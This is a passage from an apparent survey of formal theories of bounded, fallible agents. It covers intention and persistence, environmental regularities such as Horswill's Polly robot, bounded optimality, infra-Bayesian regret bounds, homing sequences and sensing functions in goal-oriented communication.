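One way to repair the theorem is to require ability. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* proves that an agent will achieve what it intends if it has a strategy for doing so, knows how to carry out that strategy, and acts on what it knows. Someone who intends to swim across a river may fail because they walk away from the bank, or because they only know how to cross by bridge.

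In this theory, a strategy selects an action only if the agent knows that, whatever the outcome, it will either have succeeded or know how to continue. The agent always performs one of the selected actions and keeps to the strategy while carrying it out. After each action it can therefore take the next one, and since the strategy has finitely many steps, the agent eventually completes it. If agents drop their intentions once they succeed, it follows that this agent will eventually drop its intention, which Cohen and Levesque had to assume.

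This proof is much more convincing, but it requires the agent to have what planning researchers call a strong plan, one that reaches the goal whatever happens, and to know at each step that the plan will work. *Combining Intentions and Know-How* acknowledges that this may be too strict for real life. A person who knows how to drive to work still won't get there if the car breaks down or a bridge collapses. The chapter suggests guaranteeing success only under normal conditions, but leaves open how an agent could tell whether conditions are normal.

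### Adding expectation

Creel stays closer to the original theory and distinguishes two strengths of intention. An agent weakly intends p if it has a persistent goal of bringing p about through its own actions. It strongly intends p if it also believes that a particular course of action it is about to take will bring p about. Creel then replaces the troublesome assumption with two others. The first is that agents don't hold weak intentions for ever. The second is that they don't put off acting for ever, which means that if an agent weakly intends p and doesn't come to believe p impossible before giving up the goal, it will at some time strongly intend p.

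If the agent is right when it believes that its course of action will bring p about, then p follows. Wishing for Kohl to be on Everest no longer guarantees that he gets there, because someone now has to act and be right about what the action will do. But the original theorem only required the agent to avoid thinking that it had succeeded when it hadn't. Now the agent has to predict correctly that a plan will succeed, and bounded agents often get such predictions wrong.

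Creel's definitions also make it easier to describe an agent that tries again. Cohen and Levesque define intending to do something as having a persistent goal to have done it, which requires the agent to believe that it hasn't just done it. Creel describes an agent that jumps for the edge of a cliff, misses and lands back on the ground. It has just jumped, so under Cohen and Levesque's definition it cannot intend to jump again. Creel solves this by including the expected result in the intention. The agent intends to jump and end up within reach of the edge, which it hasn't done yet.

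The original definition also requires an agent to foresee every step before it starts. Singh's counterexample is a café worker who has orders for tea and coffee and picks up a cup before deciding which to pour. Creel's weak intentions cover such cases. In a later paper with the same title as the thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger suggest that an agent can hold several weak intentions at once and interleave their partial plans.

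### When trying again helps

Persistence should matter most when single attempts are unreliable. Singh noted that Cohen and Levesque's theory has no "fairness" assumption, under which an agent that repeatedly attempts an action eventually succeeds. The courier with ten junctions shows how much such an assumption can add. Its shortcut gets it through a single trip with probability 0.35. Suppose it can return to the start after each failed trip, and the junctions have new columns of figures on the next one. It arrives within five trips with probability 1 − 0.65^5, or about 0.88, and within ten trips with probability about 0.99.

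If the columns stay the same, however, the shortcut gives the same wrong answers every time and the courier never arrives. Repeating an action helps when it failed by chance, but a faulty calculation usually gives the same wrong result again. An agent that has made a logical error therefore has to do something different on the next attempt to benefit from persistence, such as adding up the whole column or trying the other road.

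Even with new columns, the two false beliefs that the theorem excludes limit what persistence can achieve. Let s be the chance that a trip succeeds, and r the chance that the courier stops after a failed trip, either because it thinks it has arrived or because it despairs. If it otherwise keeps trying, its chance of ever delivering the parcel is

s / (s + (1 − s)r).

With s = 0.35 and r = 0.1, this is about 0.84, and extra time does not improve it. With r = 0.5, it falls to about 0.52. An agent that is occasionally wrong about whether to stop can therefore still have a useful guarantee, though not the certainty Cohen and Levesque wanted.

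Singh thinks that a rational agent should sometimes give up a goal without believing that it has reached the goal or that it never will. He imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars but doesn't want to suffer through the training. Under Cohen and Levesque's basic definition, Joe has to persist until he has been to Mars or believes that he never will. Singh proposes that agents decide in advance how much effort a goal is worth, and reconsider only when they have put in more than that or run out of low-effort, low-risk things to try. For a courier that never stops early by mistake, a limit of five trips would mean accepting a 12% chance of failure.

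### Agents that make logical errors

Levesque (1990) describes the agents in this line of work as having "neither complete nor correct beliefs about the world". But the logic allows them to be wrong only about facts, because its axioms for belief make every agent logically omniscient. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the same problem in their logic, as do Creel and colleagues in theirs.

Cohen and Levesque's proof doesn't use these axioms. It relies only on when the agent gives up its goal and what it believes about p by then, so it would also work for an agent that makes logical errors elsewhere, but such an agent would find the conditions harder to meet. A courier with accurate maps could add up the distances wrongly, conclude that no route is short enough for its fuel and give up. A logically omniscient courier would reach that conclusion wrongly only if it had a fact wrong.

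In a more recent theory by van Zee (2020), an agent stays committed to its intended actions as long as its beliefs and intentions are coherent. Coherence depends partly on logic, so an agent with limited reasoning could drop a good intention because it wrongly detects a contradiction.

Goldman and Lang try to account for fallible agents by representing beliefs as sentences. An agent believes p if it holds a sentence expressing p, much as a computer might store it in a list. The list can contain "the parcel is for number 14" and "number 14 is the house with the red door" without containing "the parcel is for the house with the red door". A designer can then write axioms describing the limited inferences the agent does make.

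Goldman and Lang treat goals as sentences too. In an earlier theory by James Allen, a goal stands for the set of time intervals during which it holds. All goals that never hold therefore count as the same goal, so an agent that wanted to find the largest prime number would also want to build a perpetual motion machine. Sentences distinguish these goals and can also include deadlines, as in their example of a robot that has to be at the station with a cocktail when its boss arrives.

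Goldman and Lang still assume that agents drop every goal eventually, but they also require an agent with a persistent goal to be willing to commit to a plan. Writing beliefs as sentences allows the agent to miss an inference, but doesn't determine which inferences it will miss. A proof that the courier succeeds would need a further axiom ensuring that the courier connects the address on the parcel with the red door while still standing in front of the door.

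## Regularities in the environment that replace reasoning

An agent that makes a logical error can sometimes reach its goal without finding the error. Suppose every wrong road on the courier's route is a dead end, and the courier can go back to the junction and cross off the road it has tried. Each junction has two roads, so after one mistake the courier takes the right one. It always arrives, even if the columns of figures never change. Its shortcut picks the wrong road one time in ten, so over ten junctions it can expect 10 × 0.1 = 1 wrong turn per trip.

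The courier arrived with probability 0.35 when it couldn't recover from mistakes. Now it is certain to arrive, whether or not its errors are independent. An adversary who chose all the figures could cause ten wrong turns, but the courier would still arrive. Because the dead ends guarantee arrival, a courier that tossed a coin at each junction would also arrive, after five wrong turns on average. The shortcut only saves four detours on average.

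The dead ends are a regularity, a fact that holds throughout a class of environments and that the agent can rely on without deriving it. To use a regularity in a proof, a designer states it, shows that it lets a rule that takes little computation replace the full calculation, and works out when this fails. The courier's guarantee fails if a wrong road has no way back, or if an unreliable sign makes the courier cross off the right road. The courier can follow its rule without knowing why it works.

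### A robot that steers by the carpet

In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill works through a proof of this kind for Polly, a robot that gave tours of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly has to turn towards the side with more free floor. A common way to find free floor is to compare images from two cameras. Nearby objects shift more between the images than distant ones, so a program can calculate how far away everything is and map the free floor. This takes a lot of computing. It also works poorly on the laboratory's carpet, which looks blank from a distance and gives the program nothing to match. The program has to assume that blank areas are flat, so even this more general method relies on a regularity.

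Polly uses one camera and a rule that needs much less computation. Its program scans each column of the image from the bottom up until it finds texture. Polly then turns towards the side where the blank strip below the texture is tallest.

Horswill justifies this rule by transforming the first method into the second, one step at a time. Polly only needs to determine which side has more room, so any quantity that always increases with distance can replace distance, including height in the image. If a camera at height h with focal length f points straight ahead, a spot on the floor at distance n appears fh/n below the horizon. Doubling the distance halves this drop, so farther spots appear higher up. Polly's camera points somewhat downwards, but Horswill proves that farther spots still appear higher.

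Judging an obstacle's distance by its height in the image requires obstacles to rest on a flat floor without overhanging it. A table breaks this condition because its top juts out beyond its legs. The edge of the top appears higher in the image than the floor beneath it, so it seems farther away than it is. Detecting texture can replace recognising obstacles if the carpet is blank and the obstacles are textured.

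Horswill calls two mechanisms conditionally equivalent if they behave the same way in every environment that meets a stated condition. Suppose a general method works in a set of environments H, and a designer simplifies it in steps that rely on conditions C₁, …, Cₙ. The simplified method then works at least in those environments in H that meet all n conditions. By separating the steps, a designer can also see which one needs repair. On a patterned carpet only the last step fails, so the designer could detect the carpet by its colour and keep everything else.

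Horswill (1993) reports in *Polly* that the robot made errors where the conditions failed. On one level of the building, where the floor was very shiny, it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. It also braked for strong shadows, and it mistook the boundaries between carpets for obstacles until Horswill added a special case for them. These errors only delayed the robot. In parts of a building at Brown University, the edge between floor and wall was too faint for the program to detect. This failure is more dangerous because the robot may treat a wall as free floor.

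### Finding the way without a plan

The laboratory's layout lets Polly avoid planning as well. The corridors form a grid of four junctions by two, so Polly can go north when its goal is to the north, east when its goal is to the east, and so on. It doesn't have to search a detailed map for a path, as a route planner would.

Horswill's proof uses a progress function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the agent's rule lowers this number by at least a fixed amount ε at every step, an agent that starts with the number at Φ reaches the goal within Φ/ε steps. For Polly, the number is how many corridors it has left to travel. Traveling along one lowers the number by 1, and no two junctions are more than 3 + 1 = 4 corridors apart.

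The rule also tolerates some false beliefs. If Polly misses a junction, it notices at the next one that it has gone too far and turns back, with no plan to revise. But if it thinks it is east of its goal when it is really at the western edge of the building, one part of its program keeps steering it west while another keeps turning it away.

| Regularity | Calculation it replaces | Where it fails |
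|---|---|---|
| Obstacles rest on a flat floor | Measuring distances | Overhanging objects |
| The carpet is blank and obstacles are not | Recognising obstacles | Reflections, shadows, carpet edges |
| Corridors form a grid | Searching for a route | Networks with missing links |
| Polly faces the way it is going | Remembering which direction it chose | While it is still turning |

### Regularities that people maintain

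Polly's designer found the regularities already in place, but people also create them. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill use "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary ways of doing things in it. For example, customers don't have to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, because shops keep butter in the dairy section, which they can recognise from a distance.

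Hospital staff can't tell by looking whether an instrument is sterile, so they rely on conventions. They assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin. This inference takes little reasoning because other people have already sterilised and wrapped the clean instruments and thrown away the dirty ones. Staff keep cleaning even when nobody needs it at that moment, and Agre and Horswill note that they would still wash their hands if a hospital temporarily had no patients. The convention spreads the work over many people and times, so that nobody has to do it all when a decision is urgent.

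Agre and Horswill's program Toast, a simulated short-order cook, shows how much an agent can do by relying on such conventions. In one run, without storing a plan, it makes an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, sets the table and cleans up. It repeatedly picks some food that it has started to prepare and looks up the next action. If the tools for that action are clean, it acts. Otherwise, it cleans one of them.

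A progress function explains why this can work. Each food goes through a fixed series of states, as when an egg is fresh, then broken, then beaten, then cooked. The progress function is the number of steps that remain for all the dishes. Every action either lowers this number or cleans a tool that the next step needs, and cleaning a tool never undoes a step, so the number eventually reaches zero. The cook also has to get back to each pancake before it burns.

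The argument assumes that the kitchen has enough equipment. A spoon can be used again once someone has washed it, but a bowl full of batter or an occupied burner may be unavailable for a long time. Agre and Horswill observe that people who cook for more guests than their kitchen is equipped for can end up with tasks that block each other. They then have to plan or buy more equipment.

### Machines that carry information without drawing inferences

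A designer can also do the agent's reasoning in advance and build the results into a machine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's theory of situated automata describes what such a machine knows. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this theory with the usual view that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence expressing it or can derive one from other stored sentences.

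*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) defines a part of a machine as carrying the information that p if p is true whenever that part is in its current state. A thermostat's switch, for instance, could carry the information that the room is cold without containing any sentence about rooms, because the designer has made its position match the temperature.

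Rosenschein and Kaelbling give the example of a memory cell that stores a number v, meaning that Fred is at least v years old. If the cell contains 14 and a report arrives that Fred is at least 16, the machine keeps the larger number. If the voting age is 18, another part of the machine can compare the number with 18 to determine whether Fred is definitely old enough to vote. A compiler does the logical work before the machine starts running, using a description of the environment, so the running machine only has to compare numbers.

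We can prove by induction that the cell stays correct. The designer makes sure that its initial value means something true. The designer has also worked out what must be true at the next moment if the cell's value and the machine's inputs are true now, and the machine stores a value that means this or something weaker. The new value is therefore true too. In Fred's case, an old lower bound remains correct because nobody gets younger.

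This definition brings back logical omniscience, because a state that guarantees p also guarantees everything that follows from p. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, present this as an advantage, because the machine satisfies a standard logic of knowledge without storing formulas. But a bounded agent still has to use the information. A cell containing 91 carries the information that the number isn't prime, since 91 = 7 × 13, but a machine that has to act differently for primes needs a circuit that turns 91 into the right action. As Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledge, a circuit can always give its answer in constant time, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many components. The designer can therefore do only some of the agent's reasoning in advance.

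The information is also only as reliable as the designer's description of what can happen. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) shows that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend, often subtly, on assumptions about the system. On the blank carpet, for example, a signal from Polly's texture detector carries the information that there is an obstacle ahead, but on the shiny floor the same signal may come from a reflection.

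### When knowing less helps

Psychologists study regularities under the name "ecological rationality", which means judging a rule by how well it works in the environments it suits. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives three reasons why a bounded agent may do well to use simple rules. Simple rules save effort, the agent may be unable to carry out anything more complicated, and in some environments simple rules are more accurate than complicated ones.

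The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer found that people can give better answers when they know less. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. Under the recognition heuristic, if they have heard of only one, they pick that one. If they have heard of both, they use whatever else they know, and if they have heard of neither, they guess. The heuristic works because large cities tend to be in the news more often.

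Suppose there are N cities and the person has heard of n of them. Let α be how often they are right when they recognise one city, and β how often they are right when they recognise both. Counting the pairs of each kind gives their overall accuracy:

[2n(N − n)α + n(n − 1)β + (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2] / [N(N − 1)].

With N = 100, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, someone who has heard of 60 cities gets 68% of the questions right. Someone who has heard of all 100 gets only 60%, because they can't use recognition to tell cities apart. In general, the formula gives an accuracy of β for someone who knows every name and (2α + (N − 2)β)/N for someone who knows all but one name. The second accuracy is higher exactly when α > β.

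The psychologist Thorsten Pachur has objected that this comparison keeps α and β fixed while n changes, although in real data they often change with n. People who have heard of more cities may also know more about each one. If the person who knows all 100 names were right 70% of the time, they would beat the person who knows 60. The formula is correct, but it predicts that less knowledge will help only if people learn new names without learning much else.

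A good rule can still produce bad choices. In Thorstad's example, someone looking for a hotel decides to book the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. They pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one at the top of their price range. Thorstad judges the rule and the choice separately, so using the rule can be rational even if this booking isn't.

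### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality applies to an agent's program, its rule for choosing, rather than to any single choice. Of all the programs that machine M can run, a bounded-optimal program l maximises V(l, M, E), the average score over a class of environments E, weighted by their probabilities.

By this standard, it can be right to accept errors. Suppose each dead end delays the courier by 20 minutes, and with the shortcut it loses an average of 2 minutes per junction to dead ends. If adding up the whole column took 3 minutes longer than the shortcut, the courier would do better to use the shortcut and accept the occasional mistake.

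Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for machines that face one separate problem after another. The machine has a stock of rules, each with a known running time t and quality q, which is the average score of the actions it selects. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If each second of running time lowers the score by c, the best program is the rule with the largest q − ct.

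The harder case is a deadline that comes at a random moment. The machine runs several rules in turn, and when the deadline arrives it follows the best rule that has finished. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds.

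If the machine runs them in this order, the first rule finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, and the third never finishes in time. The deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the average score is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No other sequence scores higher, although the second rule alone scores the same. If the first rule took only 1 second, running it before the second would raise the score to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. A quick, poor rule is then worth running first because it gives the machine something to fall back on.

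With many rules, there are too many sequences to test them all. Russell and Subramanian prove that some best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality. This lets a designer build the answer from shorter sequences. Let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t, and let P(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by then. Adding rule i after a worse rule k raises the score by qᵢ − qₖ, but only if the deadline comes after t. So

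S(i, t) = max over k of [S(k, t − tᵢ) + (qᵢ − qₖ)(1 − P(t))].

The designer fills in a table of these values and reads off the best program.

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks for reading postcodes. The slower networks were more accurate, but the machine had to finish each letter before the next one arrived. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

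The construction also tolerates false beliefs about the rules. Suppose the machine has learned its rules from experience, each is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and its estimates of their quality are off by at most ε_q. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program scores at most ε + 2ε_q below the best one. The 2ε_q term arises for the same reason as the 2ε loss from choosing between actions with slightly wrong estimates. The designer still has to know the probabilities of different deadlines, and the proof compares the program only with other sequences of rules of this kind.

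### Guarantees from a partial description

A designer may know only part of how an environment works, and too little to assign probabilities to the rest. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, covers this case. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the environment, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a description that specifies only a set of possible environments, and it chooses the action with the best worst case over that set.

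*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambling machine with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, even in response to how the agent plays. An agent that compares the arms by their worst cases always pulls the second and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would make the same choice, but one that started with different beliefs about them might not.

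An agent can handle an unfinished calculation in a similar way. If the courier has added up the large figures and knows that the rest come to at most 200, it knows a range that contains the total. Only one number in that range is logically possible, but any result the courier can guarantee across the whole range also holds for the true total, because adding cases to a set can lower its worst case but never raise it.

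Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to agents that have to learn which partial descriptions are true. In each round, the agent chooses an action a, observes the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A description M gives a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes for each action. Let f(a) be the lowest average reward that this set allows. By choosing the best action, an agent that knew M could secure max f(a) per round. The regret after T rounds is

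T · max f(a) − (the total reward the agent can expect),

taken in the worst environment that fits M.

Several descriptions can be true at once. One might be that the second arm gives an average reward of 0.4, and another that the first arm gives 0.6. If both are true and the agent has low regret for each, its average reward will be nearly 0.6 or more. The agent can therefore do well without even a nearly complete description of its environment.

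Appel and Kosoy prove an upper bound on this regret of

2T · D(ε) + A + 2Tδ, with ε = √(B/T).

Here B limits the total error in the agent's predictions, A limits how much it overestimates its rewards in total, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. D(ε) is roughly the most the agent can lose per round because it can't yet tell certain descriptions apart. If D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and A and B grow slowly enough, the average regret per round falls to zero.

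To keep A and B small, Appel and Kosoy use an imaginary prediction market, an idea partly taken from Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction. Each description has a trader who bets against the agent's predictions when they conflict with that description. The agent sets its predictions so that the traders' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If its predictions kept conflicting with a true description, that description's trader would keep making money until it had more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. Another trader profits when the agent is too optimistic. Doubling the number of descriptions raises the limit B by only about 0.7, so long lists of descriptions are not much of a problem for this method.

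For tasks with repeated episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, T. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on the average regret per episode falls by a factor of about 10, and the old one by a factor of about 4.6. The agent gets a fresh start in every episode, so these results don't cover errors it can never undo.

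Planning for the worst case can also be a poor strategy. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm of a gambling machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky versions, the better arm occasionally costs the agent 1,000. When 99% of the machines were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage both had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. But when only 1% were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, the expected loss from pulling the worse arm of a safe machine 99 times, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right percentage.

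Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small problems whose state never changes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has much better bounds but isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm could achieve a similar bound for repeated episodes. Their guarantee therefore covers agents that know very little about their environment, but not yet those with little time to compute.

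## Signs that reveal the situation or show progress

A sign is an observation from which an agent can learn which of several situations it is in or whether it is making progress. An agent can't learn either from a regularity, because a regularity holds in every environment in a class. A street name shows a courier's location. Falling numbers on milestones show that the courier is getting closer to the destination, even if the courier is lost.

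The street name corrects a false belief about the courier's location, which helps if the courier knows what to do there. With the milestones, the courier can change roads when the numbers rise, without finding out which of its beliefs was wrong. This is especially useful against logical errors, because an agent that has made one usually can't tell where it went wrong.

### Acting to find out where you are

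Sometimes an agent needs to take a few actions to find out where it is, because no single observation is enough. Suppose a robot is in one of four rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and only room 4 is lit. The robot can move one room west or east, and it stays put if a wall blocks it. It has a correct map but doesn't know which room it is in. If the room is dark, it could be in room 1, 2 or 3.

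The robot moves west twice and notes whether it sees light at the start and after each move.

| Starting room | Rooms visited | What the robot sees | Final room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | dark, dark, dark | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | dark, dark, dark | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | dark, dark, dark | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | light, dark, dark | 2 |

The robot is now in room 1 if it saw only darkness, and in room 2 otherwise. Either way, it knows where it is, although it may never learn where it started. A single move west would not have been enough, because a robot that saw darkness twice could be in either room.

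"West, west" is a homing sequence, a fixed list of actions after which the agent's observations determine its current state. To define this exactly, write q⟨h⟩ for everything the agent observes when it carries out the list h from state q, and qh for the state it ends in. Then h is a homing sequence if, for all states p and q,

p⟨h⟩ = q⟨h⟩ implies ph = qh.

A designer can build a homing sequence step by step for any environment with n states, as long as each action has a fixed result and, for any two states, some list of actions tells them apart. If the sequence so far is not yet a homing sequence, two starting states produce the same observations but lead to different final states. The designer adds actions that tell those two final states apart, so the two starting states now produce different records of observations. Each addition increases the number of possible records by at least one.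 There are at most n records, one for each starting state, so the designer needs at most n − 1 additions. Each addition needs at most n − 1 actions, which gives a homing sequence of at most (n − 1)² actions. For the four rooms this limit is nine, though two are enough. Ravikumar and Xiong (1996), in *Randomized parallel algorithms for the homing sequence problem*, note that a computer can construct a homing sequence in time proportional to n³.

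The robot does almost no reasoning, since it only looks up its observations in a table. Its earlier beliefs about its location don't matter. Even if it was sure it had started in room 3 when it had really started in room 4, the table gives the right answer after two moves. But the map has to be correct, the robot has to see the light reliably, and the sequence must not lead it into a trap.

*Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) applies these sequences to the harder problem of an agent that has no map. To learn what an environment does, an agent needs to try different actions from the same state, and earlier methods relied on a teacher who could reset the environment each time. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such teacher. But if it carries out a homing sequence twice and gets the same observations, it must have ended in the same state both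 times. It can therefore use those observations as a name for the state and continue its experiments from there.

### Sensing whether a strategy works

Knowing its location doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what to do there. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) studies an agent that needs help from another party whose language it may not understand. The standard example is a computer that has to print documents on a printer whose format it doesn't know. The paper calls the agent the user and the other party the server. The server and the rest of the world make up the agent's environment. An imaginary referee watches the world and judges whether the agent is achieving its goal, but the agent may not hear the verdict.

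In a simple version there are two possible printers. In each round, the computer receives a bit, 0 or 1, that it has to get printed. One printer prints whatever bit the computer sends, and the other prints the opposite. A computer that knew which printer it had could use either one, but without feedback no strategy works for both. Whatever bit the computer sends, exactly one of the two printers would print the right bit, so over an endless series of rounds at least one of them would print infinitely many wrong bits. If the computer can see what comes out, it can succeed with either printer by sending the bits unchanged and, if the first one comes out wrong, reversing every bit from then on.

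Goldreich and colleagues generalise this by letting the referee give a provisional verdict of "fine", "failing" or "undecided" after each round. The agent succeeds if the referee gives only finitely many "failing" verdicts and doesn't stay undecided forever. They call a goal forgiving if the agent can still achieve it no matter how late it adopts a good strategy. For example, printing an endless stream of documents with finitely many mistakes is a forgiving goal, but delivering a single vase unbroken isn't.

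A sensing function is a rule, computed from the agent's own observations, that reports whether the goal is being achieved. In each round it gives a good report or a bad one. To be useful it needs two properties:

- **Safety:** if the agent keeps to a strategy that fails, it will, with probability 1, receive infinitely many bad reports, whichever server it is dealing with.
- **Viability:** for every server in the class, at least one of the agent's strategies receives only good reports after a limited grace period, whatever state the environment is in when the agent adopts it.

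Juba points out in *Compatibility among Diversity* that viability and safety are each trivial to achieve without the other. A function that always gives good reports is viable, and one that always gives bad reports is safe.

Safety allows the agent to be wrong for a while. It may receive good reports for a thousand rounds while it is failing, provided that bad reports eventually arrive. Cohen and Levesque's theorem about persistence, by contrast, required competence, so the agent could never believe that it had succeeded when it hadn't.

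### Why switching after a bad report works

Suppose the agent has a list of strategies U₁, U₂, U₃, …, with a grace period for each. It starts with U₁ and ignores all reports during the grace period, because they may be about damage done earlier. Once the period ends, it moves to the next strategy as soon as it receives a bad report. Goldreich and colleagues prove that this method achieves any forgiving goal of the kind described if the sensing function is safe and viable.

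By viability, the list contains a strategy Uₖ that receives only good reports after its grace period with this server. This holds whatever state earlier strategies left the environment in, because viability covers every starting state. If the agent reaches Uₖ, it therefore never leaves, so it switches at most k − 1 times.

The agent switches only finitely often, so it eventually follows some strategy Uⱼ forever, which may be Uₖ or an earlier one. After the grace period, Uⱼ never receives a bad report, because the agent would have switched if it had. So Uⱼ receives only finitely many bad reports.

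By safety, a failing strategy would almost certainly have received infinitely many negative signals. So, with probability 1, the referee returns "failing" only finitely often while the agent follows Uⱼ, and doesn't stay undecided forever. The agent spent only a finite time on the strategies before Uⱼ, so they added only finitely many failures. The goal allows finitely many failures, so the agent succeeds.

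The agent doesn't need to understand the server. The proof holds even if the agent is completely wrong about why its final strategy works, and even if it chose each earlier strategy because of a logical error. The designer only needs to know that the list contains a good strategy and that the sensing function has the two properties.

The proof can also be extended to cases where a good strategy receives an undeserved bad report after its grace period with probability up to 1/3. The agent can go through its list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so that it keeps returning to every strategy. The chance that it leaves the good strategy five times is at most (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%.

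### When an agent can do without sensing

Whether an agent needs sensing depends on whether it has to know when to stop. One example of a finite goal is getting one document printed and then switching off. If a strategy achieves this with every server in a class, the document must almost always have been printed by the time the strategy stops. So the rule "give a good report when the strategy stops" is a safe and viable sensing function. Juba states that an agent can achieve a finite goal with every server in a class if and only if such a function exists for that class.

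With an endless goal, the agent may succeed without ever knowing it. For example, suppose a caretaker has to unlock a distant gate by remote control every day but can't see whether it opens. One code on a long list works, and wrong codes do no harm. The caretaker sends the first code on the first day, the first two on the second day, and so on. If the right code is number 30, the gate stays shut for 29 days and opens every day after that. Goldreich and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each task succeeds if the right message arrives at some point, whatever else arrives with it. This result depends on wrong attempts being harmless, which they aren't in the example of the two printers.

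If an agent's strategy always succeeds at an endless goal, a sensing function that gives only good reports is technically safe, because there are no failures to report. Sensing is therefore "necessary" for endless goals only in a sense that doesn't help a designer. In practice, sensing is useful for these goals because prompt reports limit the number of failures.

Goldreich and colleagues also show that a sensing function may have to handle deceptive servers even if the agent expects to meet only helpful ones. Suppose a deceptive server could make the function report success while the agent was failing. Someone could then build a server that helps anyone whose messages start with a certain long prefix and deceives everyone else. This server would count as helpful because some agent could use it, but it would deceive any agent that didn't know the prefix. So if a function reports failures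 promptly and reliably with all helpful servers, it must also do so with all unhelpful ones, though its chance of error may double.

An agent can sometimes check answers that it couldn't have found itself. If a server claims to have factored a large number, the agent can multiply the factors. For other problems, it can use an interactive proof, a series of questions designed to very probably reveal a wrong answer. These checks matter for bounded agents because they rely on calculation alone, and an agent may be able to recognise a logical error even if it can't avoid making one.

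### The cost of trying everything

Trying strategies one after another can take a very long time. Suppose a printer ignores every message that doesn't start with a ten-bit password. An agent that tries the possible passwords in turn may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts, or 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 if the password has twenty bits.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that no method avoids this. Until the agent finds the password, it gets silence whatever it sends, so it learns only that its latest guess was wrong. Suppose someone picks the ten-bit password at random. After 512 rounds, the agent has tried at most half of the possibilities, so the probability that all 512 rounds have failed is at least 1/2. The expected number of failures is therefore at least 256, and this lower bound doubles with every extra bit.

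For the switching rule they also prove an upper limit. If bad reports arrive within b rounds, grace periods last at most b rounds, and the kth strategy on the list is the first that works, the expected number of failures is at most

4(k − 1)b + 2b.

With b = 3 and k = 10, this is 114. The limit grows in proportion to the strategy's place on the list, so the agent should put the strategies it considers most likely to work at the top. It loses little or nothing if its beliefs about the server are right, and it still succeeds, but later, if they are wrong.

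Practice can reduce the harm that bad strategies do during the search. A person with a new printer prints a test page before a 300-page report. Goldreich and colleagues consider agents that can reset the server before each task and give it practice tasks as well as real ones. By starting with the smallest tasks, such an agent discovers most of its bad strategies before they spoil a large task, and it needs to spend only a fixed fraction of its time on practice.

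### Reports that rule out many strategies at once

A report that a password guess was wrong rules out only that guess. A report can rule out much more when the agent only has to answer yes or no. Suppose the agent has 1,024 candidate rules, one of which always gives the right answer, and it always gives the answer that most of the remaining rules give. When it learns that an answer was wrong, it can discard every rule that gave that answer, which is at least half of those remaining. After at most ten mistakes, only one rule is left.

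This is an example of online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* shows that finding a working strategy is the same problem when each round is a separate task, feedback on each task arrives in the next round, and the strategies are simple rules from messages to replies. A learner that makes at most m mistakes can be turned into an agent that fails at most m + 1 times with any server that one of the rules can handle. Conversely, an agent that always fails at most m times can be turned into a learner that makes at most m mistakes.

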